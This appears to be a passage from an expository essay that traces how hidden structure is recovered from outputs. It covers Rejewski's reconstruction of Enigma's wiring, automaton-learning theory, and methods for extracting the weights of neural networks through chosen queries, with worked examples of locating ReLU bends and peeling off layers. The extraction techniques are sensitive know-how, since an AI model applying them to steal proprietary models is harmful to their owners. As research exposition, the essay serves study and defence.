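The last ambiguity is the same symmetry, now between the left-hand rotor and the reflector. Paño Badía points out that data from only two rotor orders cannot remove it, because her third rotor is next to the reflector in both. She removes it with a complete sample message for a third order, with that rotor on the right.

The Poles had such a sample. The French material included 1930 German instructions for the machine, which gave a plain text, its actual encipherment, and the daily key and message key used. According to Rejewski, the work consisted of deciphering parts of several messages and adjusting the rotors until the text came out without errors, and the German sample made this easier. In later editions, the Germans replaced the sample with a fictitious one.

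Text like this also shows the position at which a rotor turns its neighbour. An analyst who assumes that the middle rotor stays still will decipher correctly up to the letter where it moves and get nonsense after that. Paño Badía finds this position for one rotor from the sample message and for the other two from intercepted messages.

### The entry drum

Rejewski could have started on this calculation once he had the plugboard settings, but his first attempts failed. The entry drum of the commercial Enigma on his desk followed the order of the keyboard, beginning q, w, e, r, t, z. The army's machine had the same keyboard, so he assumed it had the same entry drum.

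According to the equations, UV, VW and WX must be conjugate and so have the same cycle structure. This holds whatever the wiring of the right-hand rotor and whatever is behind it, so an analyst can run the check before recovering any part of the machine. Rejewski's products failed it. The data from the worked example show the effect:

| Assumed entry drum | Cycle lengths of UV | Cycle lengths of VW | Cycle lengths of WX |
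|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard order | 7, 7, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 13, 13 |
| Alphabetical order | 13, 13 | 13, 13 | 13, 13 |

Under the wrong assumption, U, V, W and X still consist of swaps, so the cycles of their products come in pairs of equal length. But no relabelling can turn the first product into the second, so there is no K to find.

An arithmetical slip, a mistake in one of the guessed message keys, or a move of the middle rotor could all cause this kind of failure, so the failure alone did not identify the cause. Rejewski suspected the middle rotor and repeated the calculation with material from other days. It failed every time, although the middle rotor had less than a one in a hundred chance of spoiling three randomly chosen days in a row. He lost so much time over this that the bureau considered giving up work on Enigma again.

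In the end Rejewski questioned his assumption about how the entry drum was wired. There are 26! ways to wire one, and the failed check did not show which was right. He reasoned that if the Germans had not connected the contacts in keyboard order, they had probably used alphabetical order. The first test succeeded, and he recalled that the numbers for the rotor's connections began to flow from his pencil "as if under a magic spell".

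The British had the same difficulty and did not solve it. When Polish, French and British cryptologists met near Warsaw in July 1939, Dillwyn Knox, the leading British specialist, first asked how the entry drum was connected. Knox was furious when he learned how simple the answer was, according to a book by his niece that Rejewski cites. Gordon Welchman, in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, writes that Knox's team was close to success but was held up because it failed to make a guess that seems obvious in retrospect. Casselman attributes Rejewski's guess to unbelievably good luck.

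Luck helped, but Rejewski could also test whether a guess was right within a few hours of pencil work. He later noted that the entry drum's connections could be deduced instead of guessed, and *Rejewski's equations* (Wright, 2018) returned to the problem of solving for them. Rejewski also found it ironic that the bureau's purchase of a commercial Enigma, meant to make the military one easier to break, had greatly hindered the work.

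### What the stolen keys were worth

The tables came from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher office who sold documents to French intelligence under the code name Asche. Captain Gustave Bertrand, who ran the French service's radio intelligence section, passed them to Warsaw. Gaj and Orłowski stress in *Facts and Myths of Enigma* (2003) that the documents contained no information about the rotor wiring.

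The French had Schmidt's documents from 1931 but learned nothing about the rotors from them. *Why the French military cryptanalysis failed to break Enigma* (Foucrier, 2023) reconstructs what happened from French army archives. Bertrand's section made no serious attempt to break Enigma because its members thought the task hopeless from the start. The head of the army staff's cipher section also considered Enigma unbreakable, and his office threw the intercepted messages away. The French began to read Enigma only in January 1940, with the help of the exiled Poles.

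It is unclear whether Rejewski could have succeeded without the documents. In 1980 he wrote that he did not know whether the six equations could be solved for S, N and Q without further data. In 2003 Gaj and Orłowski wrote that still nobody knew, though they counted the entry drum as a fourth unknown.

If the entry drum is known, a rough count suggests that the six permutations determine the answer. There are about 3 × 10⁵⁰ combinations of a six-cable plugboard, a right-hand rotor and a Q, but about 2 × 10⁷⁷ conceivable sets of six permutations. Apart from the 26 equivalent versions of the rotor, a wrong combination would almost never produce the set that Rejewski had. A modern computer could find the right one by trying all 100,391,791,500 plugboards and checking whether a single K turns UV into VW and VW into WX. At a million plugboards a second, this would take about 28 hours. Rejewski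 worked with pencil and paper, so he could have had enough evidence to determine the answer and still been unable to find it.

He did know of a slower method that needed no stolen plugboard settings. It required two days with different plugboards, S and S′, but the same, or nearly the same, rotor setting. Everything between the plugboard and the reflector is identical on both days, so a single relabelling, the product SS′, turns each of the first day's six permutations into the corresponding one of the second day. After finding this product, an analyst must split it into the two plugboards, each of which swaps six pairs of letters.

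Such days are rare, but there are only 105,456 rotor settings, so, as with shared birthdays, two days are more likely than not to share a setting after about 380 days. A plugboard changes the letters in the characteristic but not the lengths of its cycles, so two days with the same rotor setting must have the same cycle lengths. Rejewski warned that days with the same cycle lengths may still have different rotor settings, and that even with a true pair the solution would be long and involve many cases.

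In his 1981 memoir, Rejewski called this alternative imperfect and laborious. He also doubted that the director of the Cipher Bureau would have kept several people on it for a long time with no certainty of success. He concluded that the intelligence material had been decisive. Lawrence (2005) tested the proposal in *Factoring for the Plugboard* and estimated that the Poles would have needed about four years for a reasonable chance of success.

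Gaj and Orłowski discuss an unpublished manuscript in which Rejewski described another method. If it works as he described, the Poles could have recovered the wiring with a single daily key instead of the two months of keys they received. The method also did not require a guess about the entry drum, but it needed about a year of intercepted message keys and longer calculations.

Most of what we know about the discovery comes from accounts Rejewski wrote from memory more than thirty years later. Borowiak and Grajek report in *Enigma History and an Unexpected Treasure Trove* that a technical account he prepared in 1940 basically confirms these later accounts, but it concentrates on the mathematics and contains little about the circumstances.

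The evidence supports Rejewski's judgement about 1932. The French tables turned a problem he could not solve by hand into one that took him weeks. The evidence does not show that the wiring would have stayed secret without them, since at least two slower methods were possible in theory. The greater danger may have been that the bureau would lose patience, as it nearly did over the entry drum, when Rejewski already had the plugboard settings.

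### The Germans change the machine

Knowing the wiring did not give the Poles the daily keys, and they could not expect the French to supply new tables every month, so they had to find each day's key from intercepted messages. Their first technique, the grid method, worked because the plugboard left 14 letters unchanged. The analysts slid a sheet showing the six permutations, A to F, over a chart of the right-hand rotor in its successive positions and looked for a place where all six implied nearly the same Q. This gave them both the rotor's position and the plugboard connections.

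For a later method, Rejewski designed the cyclometer, which joined two sets of rotors and showed the lengths of the cycles in products such as AD. The Poles spent more than a year using it to catalogue the characteristic of all 105,456 rotor settings. Because the plugboard does not affect cycle lengths, they could then look up a day's rotor setting in 10 or 15 minutes.

On 2 November 1937, when the catalogue was ready, the Germans replaced the reflector. This made every entry useless, and the Poles had to begin again by working out the new reflector's wiring. They knew much more than in 1932, because they already had the wiring of all three rotors. The grid method did not depend on the reflector, so it could still give them Q for a particular day. Since Q = MLRL⁻¹M⁻¹ and they knew the wiring of M and L, they needed only the positions of those two rotors to find R. For a given rotor order,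 there were 26 × 26 = 676 possibilities.

On 15 September 1938, operators in the military networks began choosing their own starting position for each message. They sent it in clear, followed by the message key enciphered twice from that position. Messages no longer shared a starting position, so analysts could not combine their openings into the products AD, BE and CF, on which the original solution had depended. The grid method and the catalogue stopped working on this traffic.

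The first and fourth letters of an enciphered message key still stood for the same unknown letter, and the Poles found two new ways to use this. One was a machine they called a bomb, which used the rotors of six Enigmas to run through all 17,576 positions in about two hours. The other was a set of perforated sheets that Rejewski's colleague Henryk Zygalski designed, which an analyst stacked until only one hole showed through. Both methods found daily keys, but they required the Poles to already know the rotors' wiring.

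In December 1938 the Germans added two new rotors, IV and V. Operators still put three rotors on the shaft but now chose them from five, which increased the possible rotor orders from six to sixty. The Poles had to find the wiring of both new rotors, but military messages no longer provided a characteristic.

One network, that of the Nazi party's security service, the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), had not changed its procedure. The SD had started using Enigma in September 1937 and received the new rotors with everyone else, but its operators continued to encipher their message keys from a common starting position. According to Rejewski, the Poles looked for a day when the SD had an original rotor on the right and one original and one new rotor in the other two places. They used the grid method to find the plugboard connections and the right-hand rotor's position, and then found the new rotor's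 wiring as they had found the third rotor's in 1932. On 1 January 1939 the Germans increased the number of plugboard cables, which left fewer letters unchanged and sometimes made the grid method fail. The Poles still recovered the wiring of both new rotors. The SD gave up the old procedure on 1 July 1939.

Once the Poles knew all five wirings, they could read SD messages, but they could read military messages only on days when the shaft held the three original rotors, about one day in ten. They lacked only the equipment and staff to read the rest. Each bomb would have needed 36 more pairs of the new rotors, and the Poles would have needed sixty sets of sheets instead of two. At the July 1939 meeting, they gave everything they had to the British and French.

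### The conditions for recovery

The German changes and Rejewski's own failures show what happened when each condition for recovering the wiring was missing.

| Condition | How the Poles met it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts stay the same while evidence accumulates | All army machines used the same rotors from 1932 to 1938 | The new reflector and the two new rotors each had to be recovered separately |
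| The analyst knows the general design | They studied the commercial machine and guessed the entry drum | With the wrong entry drum, the products did not match |
| The inputs are related in a known way | Operators enciphered each message key twice from a common starting position | After September 1938, only SD traffic gave a characteristic |
| Something else narrows the remaining candidates | Operators chose predictable message keys | The characteristic alone left 7,020 possibilities in the example |
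| The analyst can remove the settings that change daily | The French tables gave the plugboard connections | The slower method might have taken four years |
| The parts appear in different arrangements | The tables covered two quarters, and the manual had a sample message | The faces of neighbouring rotors could be turned without any visible effect |
| Some outputs can be checked against known or readable text | The Poles had German messages and the manual's sample | The exact angles and turning points would have remained uncertain |

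The method also depended on every part of the machine being a permutation, which no German change affected. Rejewski could therefore cancel the plugboard or a known rotor by applying its inverse, without losing information about the parts behind it. The equations were exact, so a single wrong letter or assumption usually made the cycle lengths disagree.

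## What outputs can and cannot reveal: the theory from 1956 to the 1990s

Rejewski knew from the commercial machine roughly what was inside the army's Enigma. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, imagined an investigator who knew much less. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), he asked what such a person could learn about the inside of a box by pressing its buttons and watching its output.

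In Moore's model, the box is in one of a finite number of internal states. The state determines the output, and the state and the next button pressed together determine the next state. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton. Enigma is a slightly different form of finite automaton. Its states are the rotor positions, and the lamp that lights depends on both the state and the key pressed.

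### Different insides, same behaviour

A box has two buttons, a and b, and one lamp, which is off at the start. Pressing a does nothing, and pressing b toggles the lamp. At least two mechanisms behave like this. One has two states, while the other counts presses of b up to four and starts again.

| Machine | State | Lamp | State after a | State after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | even (start) | off | even | odd |
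| Switch | odd | on | odd | even |
| Counter | 0 (start) | off | 0 | 1 |
| Counter | 1 | on | 1 | 2 |
| Counter | 2 | off | 2 | 3 |
| Counter | 3 | on | 3 | 0 |

Moore called two states indistinguishable if every sequence of presses produces the same outputs from both. In the counter, 0 and 2 are indistinguishable, and so are 1 and 3. The two states in each pair show the same lamp. Button a leaves every state unchanged, and b moves both states in one pair to the other pair, so no sequence of presses can make them show different lamps. If we merge each pair into one state, the counter becomes the switch.

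A similar procedure works for any finite automaton. We sort the states by output, split a group whenever some button takes its members to different groups, and finally merge the states left in each group. The result is the smallest machine with that behaviour, unique except for the names of its states. An investigator can at best work out this smallest machine from the outputs. No experiment can show whether the box contains it or a larger one, such as the counter.

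Moore also proved that no finite experiment can exclude every other behaviour. A box might work like the switch for 1,000 presses and then keep its lamp on forever. An investigator can rule this out only by assuming a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most ten states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 18 presses will show the difference. Someone who can return the box to its starting state could therefore determine its behaviour by trying all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sequences of 18 presses. With a limit of fifty states, the same method needs about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of 98 presses.

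Without a way to return to the starting state, an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to find. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes Moore's theorem that some machines have no two indistinguishable states, yet no single experiment can determine which state they started in. Four states are enough:

| State | Lamp | State after a | State after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
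| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the investigator presses a first, states 1 and 3 both lead to 4, so no later output can show which of them the machine started in. If the investigator presses b first, states 1 and 2 become indistinguishable in the same way. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the experiment that answers one question changes the system and makes the other unanswerable.

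With two copies of the machine in the same state, the investigator could press a on one and b on the other. The first lamp would be on and the second off for state 1, both would be off for state 2, and both would be on for state 3. Rejewski had the equivalent of many such copies, because the German operators enciphered every message key of the day starting from the same rotor position.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits given data

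An investigator who has only someone else's records can't choose the inputs. E. Mark Gold studied this case in 1978. He proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any machine with at most n states agrees with a given list of input sequences and the output at the end of each. According to *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016), Gold's proof translates a problem about satisfying logical formulas into data from a black box.

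NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists assume that no such method exists, but this assumption, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

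A later proof by Zhang makes the difficulty easier to see. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) explains how the proof turns the colouring of a graph, a set of points with some pairs joined, into a problem about automata. The same method turns a map whose neighbouring countries must have different colours into records of a box with a lamp, one button for each country and one for each border. In the records, the lamp is on at the start, and pressing any country's button turns it off. Pressing the France–Belgium button then turns the lamp on after France but leaves it off after Belgium. The France–Spain button likewise turns it on after France but not after Spain.

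France and Belgium must therefore lead to different states, as must France and Spain. Belgium and Spain have no common border, so they can share a state. The smallest machine has three states, one with the lamp on and one for each of the two colours this map needs. The same translation works for larger maps, so a fast way to find the smallest machine would also give the smallest number of colours quickly. But even deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is NP-complete.

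The difficulty comes from gaps in the records, which do not show what happens if someone presses the France–Belgium button after Spain. An investigator with the box could press the button and see, but someone with only the records has to decide which countries share a state, and each decision limits the others across the whole map.

Finding a machine only somewhat larger than the smallest one that fits the data is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993, according to Dumitru and colleagues, that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a machine whose size is within a fixed power of the smallest, whatever the power. Dumitru and colleagues show that finding the smallest machine remains NP-complete even when the data come from a single uninterrupted run of a machine with two possible inputs and two possible outputs.

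These proofs concern the worst case, and some data are much easier to use. In 1973 Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave an efficient method for data that include every input sequence up to a sufficient length. Rejewski also worked from records he did not choose, but he already knew how Enigma's parts fitted together, so he was not looking for the smallest machine among all possible ones. His records were also related in a way that let him cancel most of the unknowns.

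### Learning by asking questions

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time if the learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence of presses and finds out whether the lamp is on at the end. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine to a "teacher", who confirms that it behaves correctly or gives a sequence on which it fails.

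For the box whose lamp b switches on and off, the learner needs five membership queries:

| Presses | Lamp | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | Makes this the first state |
| a | off | Treats it as the first state again |
| b | on | Adds a second state |
| b, a | on | Treats it as the second state again |
| b, b | off | Treats it as the first state again |

Every button now leads from each known state to a known state, so the learner can propose a machine. The machine has two states. Button a leaves each state unchanged, and button b switches between them. The teacher confirms the machine, and the run ends. The result would be the same if the box contained the counter.

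This case needed no corrections because the lamp was on in one state and off in the other. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, runs L* on a harder box, whose lamp is on only when the number of b presses leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner sees that the lamp is off at the start, after a, and after b, so it proposes a machine whose lamp never comes on. The teacher answers with the counterexample bbb.

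The learner now looks for the press at which the proposed machine went wrong. According to that machine, the box is still in its starting state after one b. But two more presses of b light the lamp after b and do not light it at the start, so these must be different states. The learner adds the new state and keeps "press b twice" as a test. A second proposal also fails on bbb and provides a third state and another test, "press b once". A further membership query then reveals the fourth state. The tests separate all four:

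| Presses so far | Lamp now | After one more b | After two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

*Learning Automata* (2024), adapted from Angluin's paper, describes the algorithm as gradually extending such a table. Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, so a machine with m states needs at most m equivalence queries. The lecture notes show that for two buttons, the table takes at most 3m² membership queries. Finding the faulty press takes about log₂ n more membership queries for each counterexample of length n. A box with fifty states therefore needs fewer than 8,000 queries if the teacher always gives a shortest counterexample, while the exhaustive method needs 3 × 10²⁹ sequences.

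Much of this advantage comes from the teacher. To confirm a proposal, the teacher must know that it is right for every possible input, and a real investigator has nobody to ask. If a box's lamp comes on only after one particular sequence of twenty presses, the teacher would give the learner this sequence as a counterexample to the first proposal. Without a teacher, the learner might have to try nearly all 1,048,576 sequences of that length. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) mentions targets with a single positive input among the simple cases that a learner can't identify efficiently just by trying inputs.

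The usual substitute is to test a proposed machine on random inputs. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compared the two. If the proposed machine is wrong on 1 percent of the inputs drawn, the chance that 500 independent tests all miss the error is about 0.7 percent. Passing those tests supports a claim about inputs drawn in the same way, but not about every input. Such tests would almost never find the sequence of twenty presses. Rejewski's nearest equivalent was to decipher real messages and see whether German came out. L* also has to return the machine to its starting state before every membership query. Later algorithms avoid this by finding presses whose outputs show which state the machine has reached.

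### Changes to a network that no query can detect

The neural networks that mathematicians first studied in this way keep no internal state from one input to the next. The unknowns are the weights and constants, and simple arithmetic shows how two different sets of these numbers can produce the same output for every input.

The example below is a small ReLU network with two inputs and two neurons, or units. Each neuron has two incoming weights, a constant and an outgoing weight. The network multiplies each neuron's output by its outgoing weight and adds the results. For the inputs 2 and 1, the first neuron in the original version computes 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the second computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 1 = 3.

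| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Output for 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | in 3, −4; constant −1; out 4 | in 1, 2; constant −1; out 5 | 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 19 |
| Neurons reordered | in 1, 2; constant −1; out 5 | in 3, −4; constant −1; out 4 | 5 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 19 |
| First neuron rescaled | in 6, −8; constant −2; out 2 | in 1, 2; constant −1; out 5 | 2 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 19 |

Reordering doesn't change the output because the order of a sum doesn't matter. In the last version, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and constant doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. This also works when ReLU returns zero. For the inputs 1 and 1, the first neuron's sum is −2 originally and −4 after rescaling. ReLU replaces both with 0, and the network's output is 10 either way. Any positive factor would work in place of 2.

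Rescaling is a symmetry like the one that left 26 equivalent versions of Rejewski's rotor, but a ReLU neuron has infinitely many possible scales. The Poles had to choose among the 26 versions because the Germans changed the order of the rotors. A trained network's layers stay in the same order, so an investigator who only wants to reproduce its outputs can choose any scale. One convention is to make the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 1.

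### When the outputs determine the weights

The early theorems concerned networks that used tanh instead of ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Doubling a neuron's incoming weights no longer doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights no longer compensates. Flipping the signs of both sets of weights still leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, 2 tanh(3x) = −2 tanh(−3x).

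In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that, for tanh networks with one layer of neurons between input and output, reordering the neurons and changing signs are the only ways to alter the weights without changing the outputs. He assumed that every neuron responds to the input and affects the output, and that no two neurons in the layer compute the same sum or opposite sums. A network with ten such neurons has 2¹⁰ × 10! = 3,715,891,200 equivalent versions, which differ only in the order and signs of their weights.

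A year later, Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced a similar theorem for any number of layers. They described an unknown network in a black box and an observer who can see its outputs for arbitrary inputs. In principle, the outputs also determine how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. Charles Fefferman published the full proof in 1994, in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The theorem has three conditions:

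- Within each layer, the constants are all nonzero and differ in absolute value.
- Every weight between one layer and the next is nonzero.
- If one neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100 times the square of that layer's size.

The proof extends the network's formula to complex numbers, which have the form x + yi with i² = −1 and can be pictured as points on a plane. Fefferman and Markel used tanh(x/2), which becomes infinite when x is an odd multiple of πi. A first-layer neuron with weight 2 and constant 1 computes tanh((2t + 1)/2) for the input t. The points where this becomes infinite, called poles, lie π apart on the vertical line through −1/2. The spacing equals 2π divided by the size of the weight, so the weight must be 2 or −2, and the line's position then gives the matching constant, 1 or −1. Both versions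 have the same poles, so the sign ambiguity remains.

The poles of the second layer accumulate in an infinite cluster around each pole of a first-layer neuron, and those of a third layer accumulate around the poles of the second. The number of levels gives the number of layers, and the spacing within the clusters gives further weights. The third condition prevents rows of poles from blending together. Without it, an observer could not distinguish two rows, one at the even whole numbers and one at the odd, from a single row at all the whole numbers.

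Weights picked at random from a continuous range meet the three conditions with probability 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, object that such networks are hardly typical in current practice, because the conditions require a connection between every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers and forbid constants of zero. They looked for weaker conditions, but still had to require that no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and constant. If two do, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so outgoing weights of 5 and 1 give the same result as 3 and 3.

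That condition is not enough for every kind of neuron. Vlačić and Bölcskei give the example of clipped ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. A neuron that applies it to x always gives the same result as the average of two neurons that apply it to 2x and 2x − 1. For x = 0.7, the pair gives half of 1 plus half of 0.4, which is also 0.7. The outputs therefore do not determine even the number of neurons. But Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that for some functions arbitrarily close to clipped ReLU, the outputs determine the whole network except for the order of its neurons. Whether the weights are identifiable can thus depend on a difference in the function that is too small to measure.

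Fefferman's theorem also assumes exact outputs for every input, whereas an investigator has only finitely many, rounded outputs. Adding 10⁻¹⁰/(1 + t²) to an output would change its value at any real t by at most 10⁻¹⁰, but it would create new poles at i and −i. The theorem shows that exact outputs contain the information about the network's wiring, but it doesn't give a practical way to extract it.

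The choice of inputs matters even when the outputs are nearly exact. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes training larger networks to copy one with 512 hidden neurons, using its outputs on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The copies' mean squared error was about 0.0001 on these images but about 5 on pictures of clothing, and the method failed to recover the original weights. It succeeded when the researchers expanded the set to 180,000 images by adding versions with randomly raised or lowered overall brightness. These varied the sums inside the hidden neurons much more than the original images did. Methods for choosing queries that recover weights more directly have appeared since 2019.

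Theorists have also begun to answer the same question for attention, the part of current language models that carries information from one token to another. In its simplest form, an attention head scores each input vector against the last one and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It also computes a number from each vector, and it outputs the weighted average of these numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that chosen queries can recover such a head exactly, provided the numbers it averages are not always zero. When the input is a single vector, that vector has weight 1, so single-vector queries reveal how the head computes the numbers. When the input is two vectors, the output lies between two known numbers, and its position between them reveals the difference in scores. For vectors of 100 values, about 10,100 queries are enough.

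Even then, the queries determine only the product of the two tables of weights that produce the scores. If each table were a single number, 3 and 4 would give the same scores as 6 and 2. Most language models use many heads and add up their results. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, in these models, different sets of weights can produce the same output for every input. No method is therefore guaranteed to recover the original weights from queries unless the investigator knows more about how the heads differ.

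## Recovering the weights of small neural networks by chosen queries, 2019 to 2026

Charles Fefferman proved that the exact outputs of a tanh network determine its weights, but his proof gave no practical way to calculate them. The weights of a ReLU network are easier to recover because ReLU has a corner at zero. Elsewhere, the network only multiplies and adds, so the graph of its output consists of straight pieces. The graph bends where a neuron's sum passes through zero and the neuron switches on or off. An investigator who can choose the inputs can look for these bends and use each one to calculate the weights of the neuron that caused it.

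### Two neurons worked by hand

Suppose a network has one input, t, and two hidden neurons, and computes

2·ReLU(3t − 6) + 5·ReLU(4 − t).

The investigator knows the network has two neurons and no final constant, but does not know its six numbers. Two queries close together give the slope of the output there, and so the equation of the straight piece they lie on.

| Inputs | Outputs | Slope | Straight piece |
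|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 20 and 19.5 | −5 | 20 − 5t |
| 3 and 3.1 | 11 and 11.1 | 1 | 8 + t |
| 6 and 6.1 | 24 and 24.6 | 6 | 6t − 12 |

The investigator first measures the slopes at 0 and 6. They differ, so there is at least one bend in between. If there were only one, the two lines would meet at it, at t = 32/11 (about 2.91), with an output of about 5.45. A query there returns about 10.91, so there is more than one bend. The investigator then measures the slope halfway, at 3. The first two lines in the table meet at t = 2 with output 10, and the last two meet at t = 4 with output 12. Queries at 2 and 4 return exactly 10 and 12, which confirms both bends. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this test in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) because repeatedly halving the interval takes one query for each binary digit of a bend's position.

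The slope rises by 6 at the first bend and by 5 at the second. A neuron adds the product of its incoming and outgoing weights to the slope when it is on and nothing when it is off, so the size of each change is the size of that product. Because of the rescaling symmetry, the outputs do not determine how the product divides between the two weights, so the investigator can set each incoming weight to 1 or −1. The first neuron is then either 6·ReLU(t − 2) or 6·ReLU(2 − t), and the second is either 5·ReLU(t − 4) or 5·ReLU(4 − t).

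A neuron's bend looks the same in both versions. The two versions of the first neuron, for example, differ by 6t − 12, a straight line, which adds no bend. The slope on the far left shows which neurons are reversed. ReLU(t − 2) and ReLU(t − 4) are both zero there, while their reversed versions are positive. The slope would be 0 if neither neuron were reversed, −6 if only the first were, −5 if only the second were, and −11 if both were. The measured slope is −5, so only the second neuron is reversed. The recovered function is 6·ReLU(t − 2) + 5·ReLU(4 − t), which equals the original for every t.

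The number of possible sign combinations grows from four for two neurons to 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256. Finding the signs became one of the main obstacles to recovering the weights of larger networks.

### From bends to lists of weights

When a network has several inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. One point on the boundary is enough to find all the neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. For example, the two-input network in the previous section had a neuron with incoming weights 3 and −4, constant −1 and outgoing weight 4. It switches at the inputs 1 and 0.5, because 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

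The slope changes by 4 × 3 = 12 when we cross this point by changing only the first input, and by 4 × 4 = 16 when we change only the second. The weights are therefore in the ratio 3 to 4 in size. Raising both inputs together changes the slope by 4, which is 16 − 12 rather than 16 + 12, so the weights have opposite signs. If we call them 3 and −4, the constant must be −1 for the boundary to pass through the point. The network's other neuron stays on throughout, so its contribution cancels when we subtract one slope from the other.

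In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied what happens when a company supplies these slopes itself. A saliency map, a common way to explain a model's decision, shows how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. In its basic form, it lists the output's slope in each input direction. If the model is linear, one such list contains all its weights.

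For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, they proved that a number of queries proportional to h log h is enough, however many inputs the network has. Their algorithm finds the bends along a random line and then solves 2h linear equations for the signs. Without saliency maps, the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, because the investigator must measure each slope separately. The proof assumes that no neuron's list of weights is a linear combination of the others', so it does not cover layers with more neurons than inputs.

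In a deeper network, the boundaries bend. For example, a second-layer neuron might compute 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 3 from the outputs of two first-layer neurons. When x is negative, its boundary is the horizontal line y = 3. When x and y are both positive, its boundary is the line y = 3 − 2x. The boundary therefore bends at x = 0, where the first-layer neuron ReLU(x) switches on, and the new slope of −2 gives the ratio between the second-layer neuron's two incoming weights.

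In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that, in all but a negligible set of networks, a neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and nowhere else. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the neuron in the later layer. If neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. In principle, one can therefore work out the number of layers, the size of each and the weights from the pattern of boundaries.

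Their experiments covered less than the theorem, recovering only the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some second-layer weights remained unknown because the boundaries of the two neurons they connect never met. For instance, if one neuron is on only when the other is off, slightly changing the weight between them does not change the output, so no query can determine that weight.

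### Peeling off the layers

Carlini and colleagues treated the problem as cryptanalysis. A modern block cipher scrambles a message in several rounds, each dependent on a secret key, much as a network transforms its input in several layers. In differential cryptanalysis, an analyst encrypts pairs of chosen messages that differ slightly and compares the results. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attacks using chosen messages. Carlini and colleagues argued that it would be very surprising if neural networks, which nobody designs to resist such attacks, withstood them.

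In their attack, the investigator first searches for bends along random lines. The investigator does not yet know which layer each bend belongs to, so they apply the first-layer calculation to all of them. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same list of weights, apart from a common factor. Bends from deeper neurons give lists that depend on which earlier neurons are on, and these lists seldom agree, so the investigator keeps the lists that occur more than once.

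Once the investigator has recovered the first layer, including its signs, they can compute its output for any input and treat the rest as a smaller network. Cryptanalysts call this peeling off a layer. It becomes harder with depth because the investigator cannot directly set the values inside the network. They therefore measure slopes in many random input directions and solve a system of linear equations, rather than changing one hidden value at a time.

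On average, half of the earlier neurons are off at any given input, so their outgoing weights have no effect there. Each bend therefore gives only part of a neuron's list of weights. If one bend gives 1 and 2 for the first and second weights, and another gives 4 and 6 for the second and third, doubling the first pair makes the second weight 4 in both, and the full list is 2, 4, 6. Comparing several shared weights also tests whether two partial lists belong to the same neuron.

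The investigator recovers the signs by a separate method. If the layers narrow sufficiently from one to the next, the investigator can find one input that raises a neuron's sum from zero to 1 and another that lowers it to −1, without changing its neighbours' sums. The input that lowers the sum can be identified because it leaves the output unchanged, since the neuron stays off. For most other networks, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or about a million combinations for 20 neurons.

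Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Without correction, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues used the partly recovered network to predict where further bends should be, corrected their positions with new queries, and solved for the weights again. This typically reduced the relative error from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or less.

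| Layer sizes, from inputs to output | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
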